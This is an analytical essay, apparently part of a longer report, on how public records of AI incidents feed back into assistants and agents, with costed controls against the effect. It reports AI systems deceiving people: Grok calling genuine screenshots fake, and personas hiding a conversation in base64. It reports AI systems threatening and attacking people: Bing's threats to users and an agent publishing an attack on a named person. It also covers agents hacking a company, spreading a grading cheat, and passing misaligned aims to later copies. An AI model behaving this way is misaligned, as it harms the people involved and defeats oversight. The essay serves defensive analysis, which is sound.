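Agents have become far more capable since Leahy spoke. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents", though some refused to take part. Even so, Redwood Research considered it quite unlikely that current models would spread a lasting, hostile aim among themselves, because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expected these limits to disappear, and thought the spread of such aims during use was the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile.

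Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that a model with a long-term aim can serve it by persuading later copies to share it. Most aims end with a task, such as finishing a spreadsheet, and an agent gains nothing by passing them on. Long-term aims might therefore be passed on more often than others, even if they were rare at first.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of that post gave a good reason to doubt this. Training puts intense pressure on a model by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest over a huge number of attempts. The commenter expected the selection of text memories to be weaker and more benign. If training hasn't made a model seek power, a collection of notes is unlikely to do so. The argument is weaker if the developer worked hard to prevent power-seeking during training but did nothing about it afterwards.

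Text can at least pass on mistakes. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* describes security tests in which summaries written for an agent's next stretch of work carried wrong assumptions through several handovers. Those assumptions are still very different from a wish to take over a company.

Groups of models can also push their members towards bad behaviour. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that each behaved well alone, and found that conformity could drive the whole group into a stable misaligned state. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to cheat the grading system. The trick spread through a shared library, and some agents that were reluctant at first adopted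 it under competitive pressure. Other agents later challenged the cheating without human prompting, so a shared record can spread objections too.

For web records, the best reply to Leahy's warning is that outsiders can inspect them too. The four researchers worked outside OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' activity on the wiki using only what the agents had left there. A moderator was already deleting pages. An agent could hide its activity better in private memory files or a company's internal code, which outsiders can't read.

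But a page can be public without anyone looking at it. The agents used the wiki for roughly two months, according to Nolan, and the researchers' study came out only in September. Reading the pages doesn't reveal everything either. The researchers couldn't determine the agents' motives, and Lopez found two personas conversing in base64, an encoding that a computer can easily reverse but a person can't read at a glance.

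A quarrel preserved on the web is therefore a very unlikely cause of catastrophe. At most, public pages could help spread a harmful aim that came from elsewhere, and private channels seem better suited to that. But the four conditions aren't independent, because a more capable agent would probably also be better at maintaining an aim, persuading other models and avoiding notice. The risk could therefore rise faster than the likelihood of any one condition.

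### Evidence and severity compared

The harms with the best evidence are not always the most serious. In the rankings below, 1 means the strongest evidence or the worst plausible outcome. The severity ranks are a judgement. The first severity rank depends almost entirely on the catastrophic case, because such pages have done only modest harm so far.

| Harm | Evidence | Severity | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
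| Public pages carry aims or instructions to later copies | 1 | 1 | Agents left about 18,000 posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident; a catastrophe would need much more |
| Reports keep bringing back a bad persona | 2 | 5 | xAI confirmed that Grok took its surname from a meme; conspicuous behaviour is easy to notice and correct |
| Someone forges or plants a record | 3 | 3 | One false page can shape an answer; private people have little other coverage to protect them |
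| An assistant or agent treats a named person worse | 4 | 2 | Bing made threats and an agent published an attack, but no test has shown an old record causing worse work; many employers could rely on one assistant |
| Critics hold back | 5 | 4 | Some critics have voiced fear but published anyway; silence is hard to detect |

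## Controls at each step, and what each one costs

An old quarrel can cause these harms only if somebody publishes it, a search system indexes the page, a query retrieves it, and it affects the model's reply or action. Companies, website owners and users can interrupt this process at every step. An early control, such as deleting the page, works against every assistant at once but destroys evidence of what the assistant did, while a later one keeps the evidence but depends more on the model behaving well.

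### Share links, deletion and delisting

A provider can keep shared chats out of search results by making recipients sign in, or by adding a "noindex" instruction, which tells search engines to leave the page out. Noindex is easy to get wrong because a crawler has to open the page to read it. If the provider also blocks crawlers from opening the page, they never see the instruction, and the search engine may still list the bare address if it finds a link elsewhere. This was the problem with the shared Claude chats in July 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI dealt with its own leak by removing the option to make chats discoverable.

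Requiring a sign-in makes the record harder to check, because outsiders can't open the provider's copy and people will post more screenshots instead. With a working noindex instruction, a journalist who has the address can still open the page and check it. Neither method stops anyone from copying the text into a public post.

Deleting a page works well if it is the only one. Suppose that each page about a dispute independently has a 30 percent chance of reaching the assistant when someone asks about the user. With five pages, the chance that at least one gets through is:

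1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Deleting one of the five barely helps:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

If only one page exists, deleting it cuts the chance from 0.3 to zero once search engines have updated their copies. Someone can therefore remove nearly all of the record if nobody shared their complaint, but von Hagen and Shambaugh could not.

Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's highest court, people in Europe have also been able to ask a search engine to stop listing a page under their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), which describes the chatbot's safeguards, extends this right to the chatbot and links to a form for blocking results in Europe. Users anywhere could report a concern about a reply.

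Delisting removes a page from search results for the person's name but leaves the page online. A search for the assistant's name may still find it, and an employer outside Europe may still find it too. The search company also has to weigh each request against the public's interest in the information, which takes time, and it can wrongly remove a result or wrongly keep one.

### Rules about what to search for

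A provider can tell the model not to make certain searches, or use software to check each query before sending it. An instruction in the system prompt takes minutes to write, but the model may not follow it. Software is more dependable but can only match words, so a filter that blocks searches for "Claude" would also block searches for Claude Monet.

By contrast, Bing's leaked rules required it to search "whenever search results could be potentially helpful", regardless of the information it already had, and allowed up to three searches per turn, according to the copy Willison published. A user who asked Bing what it knew about him was almost certain to trigger a search.

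No provider seems to have published a rule against searching for the user's own name. Such a rule would annoy people who reasonably want an assistant to find what the web contains about them. The assistant could instead ask permission before it looks up the user for any other purpose. This would protect someone who wants a cover letter, but it would not stop a hiring manager's assistant from looking up Shambaugh, because the manager is the user and wants the search.

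Privacy rules don't fill this gap. In 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, required them to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. But a public complaint about a chatbot is usually neither private nor sensitive.

### xAI tells Grok not to look itself up

xAI has gone furthest in restricting searches. After Grok 4 had looked up Musk's opinions and its own surname in July 2025, the company first added a developer's comment to the system prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the comment as saying that taking preferences from the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". It also promised "a fix to the underlying model", so xAI seems to have regarded the prompt change as temporary.

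Within days, xAI added two firmer rules, both reproduced by Willison. One required Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The other covered questions about Grok's "own identity, behavior, or preferences". It stated that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and that Grok should represent "the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one", and it ended with "Avoid searching on X or web in these cases." xAI later added the words "even when asked", perhaps because users had been getting around the rule by telling Grok to search.

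The identity rule applies at two steps. The ban on searching keeps pages about Grok out of the context, and the instruction to distrust such pages covers any that get in anyway, for example through a search about AI companies. But the rule relies on Grok already having the answer. Grok 4 had no surname, so the rule could succeed only if Grok said so instead of inventing one.

Nobody seems to have published a proper test of whether the rule held. It would have been easy to run. If a tester had asked for the surname in 60 separate chats and never got "Hitler", the true rate would probably have been below 5 percent:

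1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The available evidence comes from Grok's account on X, which X briefly suspended on 11 August 2025, about four weeks after the change. NDTV (2025) reports that Grok told one user that it "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the suspension notice was fake. In another reply, it blamed X's policy on hateful conduct. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Grok told other users that the cause was a technical bug, or its own statement that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

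These replies don't show whether Grok was following the rule. If it was, it had no information about the suspension and made something up. Otherwise, it may have been repeating X users' guesses. The account may also have used a different system prompt from the Grok 4 chat product, since xAI keeps several.

Grok was making such denials before the rule existed, so the rule can't be their original cause. In early July, it told users that a screenshot of one of its own posts was fabricated, but a Spitfire News journalist had a screen recording of the original (*Now Grok is lying about its own posts*, 2025).

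By February 2026, the broad rule seems to have gone. It doesn't appear in a copy of the Grok 4.2 prompt published by elifuzz (2026), an independent collection of system prompts. A narrower rule remains, which says Grok must not search for or rely on the beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok responses" when a user asks for its opinion on a contentious political topic that doesn't require a search. A second outside copy, *Grok 4.2*, contains this rule in the same words. xAI may have fixed the model as promised and no longer needed the broad rule, or it may have moved the rule to a file that neither copy includes.

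### Answering fairly about its own failures

The narrower rule is an improvement because the broad one made it hard for Grok to be honest about itself. If a teacher asks Grok whether it ever praised Hitler, Grok has no memory of doing so, its training text may end before July 2025, and the broad rule bars it from searching, even when asked. It can honestly say only that it doesn't know, while ChatGPT and other assistants could search the news and answer correctly.

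A ban like this also protects the company's reputation, and a user can't easily tell whether an assistant doesn't know about its own failures or has been instructed to avoid the subject.

Even when an assistant can read about itself, its statements are not first-hand evidence of what happened. In January 2026, news reports said that Grok had "admitted" to lapses after it produced sexualised deepfakes of women. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objected that a chatbot's apology is no evidence that Musk or xAI thought anything had gone wrong or planned to change it. Five days after the supposed admission, Grok was still producing such images every few seconds, according to a Wired review that Techdirt quotes.

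A better rule would let the assistant report a record without adopting it. The assistant could search for documented events involving its product and describe them with sources, as it would for any other company's product. It could tell the teacher what news outlets reported, how xAI responded, and that it has no memory of the events. It would not take its name, opinions or attitude towards the user from those pages. The drawback is that the pages still enter the context, where they can affect the reply despite the rule. A provider would have to test for this, because a model that reports the quarrel accurately may still become colder towards the person who was in it.

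### Blocking sources

Software can remove a page from the search results before the model sees it. Han and colleagues chose Perplexity's agents for most of their experiments partly because its developer interface could block particular sites, allow only listed sites, or restrict results by date. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic interfaces they tried in mid-2025 had fewer filters. Blocking one site still leaves copies elsewhere, as their experiment showed, and the date filter may miss pages with no listed date.

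In elifuzz's copy of the prompt, Grok has a more specific tool, an X search that can exclude posts from chosen accounts. If xAI's software always excluded Grok's own account, Grok could not search there for its past opinions, which it did in July 2025. The search would still return other people's screenshots of Grok's replies.

A company that chooses what goes on a blocklist may choose in its own interest. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it once people pointed it out.

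Users caught this because xAI, unlike most companies, lets people read its model's prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their main products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic's published versions left out the descriptions of the model's tools, where a company might well put its rules about searching. A blocklist inside the search software would not appear in any system prompt.

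Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, could replace a fixed list. Microsoft used them in 2023 to flag harmful content in search queries, users' messages and Bing's replies. A classifier could also remove pages that attack a private person, but it would struggle to tell an attack from a report about one. Shambaugh's account of the agent's post quotes it at length, so a filter strict enough to block the post might also block his answer to it.

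### A page the assistant cannot open

Website owners can also block AI readers. Shambaugh's blog did, and he suspects this is why an AI tool made up the quotations in Ars Technica.

One of the invented sentences was a warning that inaccurate content about a person "can become part of a persistent public record". The invented quotation itself became part of that record when Ars Technica printed it. Nobody has confirmed that the block caused the fabrication, and a model can also invent quotations from a page it has read.

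If the guess is right, the block removed the best source on Shambaugh's views without reducing the demand for them. The same could happen with any control that hides pages from a model, including xAI's ban on searching. The software should therefore tell the model when a page fails to open, and the model should tell the user. A provider can test this by asking for three quotations from a blocked page and counting how often the model supplies them.

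### Marking retrieved text as someone else's claim

Once a page is in the context, the provider can label it. A useful label for a page about a quarrel would include its publisher and date, a warning that nobody has verified the quoted conversation, and a note that the conversation may involve a different model with the same product name. That note would have been useful when Grok 4 read posts about Grok 3.

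Under a related rule in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, models should treat text from web pages and other tools as untrusted data with no authority by default, so an instruction on a page counts as information, not a command. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should follow a similar rule and also be sceptical of unreliable websites. These rules are meant to counter prompt injection, so they help less against a page that only makes false claims.

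Software can also put a second model between the page and the assistant. In elifuzz's copy of the Grok 4.2 prompt, the tool for opening a page passes it to a summariser, which extracts what Grok asked for. A neutrally worded summary would remove most of an angry page's tone, which matters if the assistant mainly continues the mood of the text it reads. But a summariser can drop the sentence explaining that a transcript was a joke, and instructions hidden in the page can affect the summariser too.

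A label is easy to add, but a model that gives it too much weight will discount true reports as well as false ones. Bing and Grok both called genuine screenshots fake, and a warning that screenshots are often forged could make this worse. The provider is better placed than the model to check a screenshot, because it can compare the screenshot with its own logs. Grok's replies on X are public, so software could look up the original post unless somebody has deleted it. For private chats, a provider would have to search users' stored conversations to check a stranger's claim, and many users would reasonably object to that.

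### Microsoft's five-turn limit

Microsoft's first response to Bing's behaviour targeted conversation length. After a week of public testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* blamed sessions of 15 or more questions, saying that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions.

On 17 February 2023 the company limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It justified the limit in another *The new Bing & Edge* post by saying that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is a poor measure of how many conversations the limit cut short, because 50 messages make about 25 turns and the limit also cut short conversations of 6 to 24 turns.

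The software cleared the context at the end of each session. This removes the conversation, so it should work against a persona that a user has built up over many messages, such as the one Roose met during his two hours. It doesn't change what is on the web, so Bing can run the same search in the next session and bring back the same page.

Bing threatened von Hagen in reply to a single question, so a limit of one turn would not have prevented it. Microsoft's second reason fits his case better, since he asked about harm and manipulation and Bing answered in those terms. But Microsoft said this behavior took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it. The same post announced plans to give the model four times as much search text for some factual questions. That was a sensible way to improve answers about company finances, but if Microsoft had applied it to questions about people,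 it would also have let in more of what people were writing about Bing.

The limit was unpopular, and Microsoft soon loosened it. By the following week, Microsoft had raised it to six turns and added a counter showing how many remained. By June it was 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Microsoft also changed the product in other ways during those months, so the lack of new scandals at 30 turns doesn't show whether the original limit had been necessary or had worked.

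### Filters and training at the reply

A classifier can check the finished reply for threats. Microsoft said a flag might lead Bing to withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. In February 2023, Bing's threats to Seth Lazar disappeared, probably because of such a filter, but only after he had seen and recorded them. Checking the whole reply before showing any of it would fix this, but the user would have to wait a little longer.

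The larger cost is false alarms. Take an invented assistant that writes 10 million replies a day, of which one in 25,000 is hostile. That makes 400 hostile replies. If a classifier catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it withholds:

Hostile replies: 0.95 × 400 = 380

Harmless replies: 0.001 × 9,999,600 ≈ 10,000

About 96 percent of the withheld replies would be harmless. Many would probably be answers to people asking about threats, including people who had received one. A classifier also can't detect when a cover letter is worse than the one another user would have received.

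OpenAI has used a blunter filter that stopped ChatGPT with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. Users discovered this in late 2024 with the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it soon removed the block. Several other names triggered the same error, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT wrongly said he had gone to prison for bribery. He had helped expose the crime.

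A name filter is the only control here that reliably stops an assistant from accusing a particular person, but it can also block many legitimate uses. ChatGPT could no longer say anything about Hood, including the truth, and it failed in the same way for everyone who shared his name. An outsider could also put a filtered name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it. If a private person had asked for such a filter because of an old quarrel, an employer's assistant might have failed when processing their job application.

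Training could reduce the subtler harm. A provider could give the model pairs of requests that are identical except that one comes with a page about an old quarrel, and reward it for doing equally good work on both. No provider seems to have reported training for this, but there is some reason to expect it to work better than written rules. The leaked Bing rules required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and Bing still threatened people. Willison and Branwen both suspected that Microsoft had relied on such rules instead of giving Bing the training on people's ratings that ChatGPT had received.

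Treating users evenly should not mean ignoring their past completely. If a page reports that a user threatened to find and hurt an ex-partner, an assistant has good reason to be careful when that user asks for help locating someone. The training examples would have to separate disputes that matter to the request from those that don't, and people will disagree about some of them. Training also helps only the models that receive it. Shambaugh believes ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write an attack like the one on him if asked on their own websites, but an agent's operator can choose another model.

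### Approval and logs for agents

Bing had almost no way to carry out its threats. According to the leaked rules, its "action is limited to the chat box", so it could not have reported von Hagen to anyone. An agent with an email account and a blog needs a different safeguard, such as software that holds each outgoing message or post until a person has read and approved it. The reviewer should also see which pages the agent used, because a post about a stranger may look reasonable to someone who doesn't know where its claims came from.

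The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh had told it not to ask for approval. OpenClaw's default persona file also encourages agents to be "resourceful before asking", according to Shambaugh. But a commenter on his blog, posting as an OpenClaw agent called Ember, said its persona file requires it to ask before acting externally. An approval rule is much safer in software that the agent can't change than in a file it can edit.

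Approval takes time. Suppose an agent sends 40 messages a day and each takes two minutes to check:

40 × 2 = 80 minutes a day

Shambaugh worries about people who run a hundred agents. At that rate, they would need to spend about 133 hours a day checking, so they would soon approve everything without reading it. A more realistic rule would require approval only when an agent writes publicly about a named person or contacts somebody for the first time, and would let routine replies through. No approval rule would stop an operator who wants the attack published.

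Logs help with that case, and with finding out what happened in the others. A useful log records the agent's searches, the pages it read, changes to its memory and persona files, what it published, and any human approval. Shambaugh could only give odds on whether his attacker acted alone, which such a log could have shown. Logs are also another store of information about people who never agreed to be in it, and someone has to protect the logs and eventually delete them.

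### Von Hagen's question, control by control

Von Hagen's exchange with Bing is a good test of these controls because its details are unusually well known. Bing searched for his name and for "Bing Chat", accused him of hacking it, and said its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing had to find his tweet or a report of it to make the accusation, but it needed only his question and its system prompt to rank its rules that way, so a control can stop one without stopping the other.

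| Control | Bing accuses him of hacking | Bing ranks its rules above not harming him |
|---|---|---|
| Closing share links | Not stopped; he posted the rules himself | Not stopped |
| Deleting the tweet | Probably stopped, if Bing's index had updated and no copies remained | Not stopped |
| European delisting | Possibly stopped; the "Bing Chat" search could still find the tweet | Not stopped |
| No searches for the user's name | Possibly stopped, for the same reason | Not stopped |
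| xAI's rule on identity | Possibly stopped, if Bing applied it to both searches | Not stopped |
| Blocking Twitter | Probably stopped, unless news reports named him | Not stopped |
| Hiding pages less than a week old | Probably stopped | Not stopped |
| Labelling the tweet as unverified | Perhaps softened | Not stopped |
| Ignoring instructions in pages | Not stopped; the tweet didn't tell Bing to accuse him | Not stopped |
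| Five-turn limit | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Threat classifier | Possibly stopped | Possibly stopped |
| Name filter | Stopped | Stopped if the reply named him, as it did |
| Training for even treatment | Possibly softened | Possibly stopped, if it also taught Bing to put people first |
| Approval before acting | Not stopped, but no report to the authorities could follow | Not stopped |

The entry for xAI's rule is uncertain because von Hagen asked about two subjects at once. The rule clearly covers his question about what Bing values most, but it may not cover his question about himself, and a model that searched only for his name would probably have found the tweet anyway. The entry for the threat classifier is uncertain because the reply was polite, with praise for his intelligence and a smile at the end, but also contained a promise to report him to the authorities, which a filter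 might have caught.

Hiding recent pages would have worked here only because the tweet was new. A week later, Bing could have found it again. Hiding recent pages would also have made the chatbot useless for news, which was much of the reason for connecting it to a search engine.

None of the controls on publication and search affects the right-hand column. Microsoft could have addressed that column by telling Bing in the system prompt that no rule about secrecy outranks a user's safety. Bing might not have obeyed, but unlike most of the controls in the table, this instruction would have had no downside for users.
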